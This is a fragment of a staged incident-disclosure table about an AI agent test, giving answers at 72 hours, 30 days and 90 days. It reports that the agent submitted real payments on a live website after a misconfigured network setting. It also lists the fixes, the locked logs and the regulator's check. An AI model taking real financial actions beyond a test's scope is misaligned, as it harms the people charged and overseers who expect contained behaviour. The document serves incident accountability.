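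| 72 hours | Has it stopped? | Yes. The company suspended the test on 19 March |
| 30 days | How often did it happen? | 3 of 1,240 runs of this test, or one in 413 |
| 30 days | Why? | The practice site was down. An engineer had copied network settings from a test that needed the internet |
| 30 days | Does it recur? | The agent submitted a payment in 37 of 100 reruns |
| 30 days | What is still unknown? | Whether the agent had recognised the website as real |
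| 30 days | Where are the logs? | In storage that agents cannot alter, until March 2029 |
| 90 days | What has changed? | Tests cannot start with an open connection or without a monitor, and agents may stop when a site is down |
| 90 days | Who checked? | An engineer at the regulator, who saw no payments in 300 reruns |
| 90 days | What stays confidential? | The supplier's name and the network settings |
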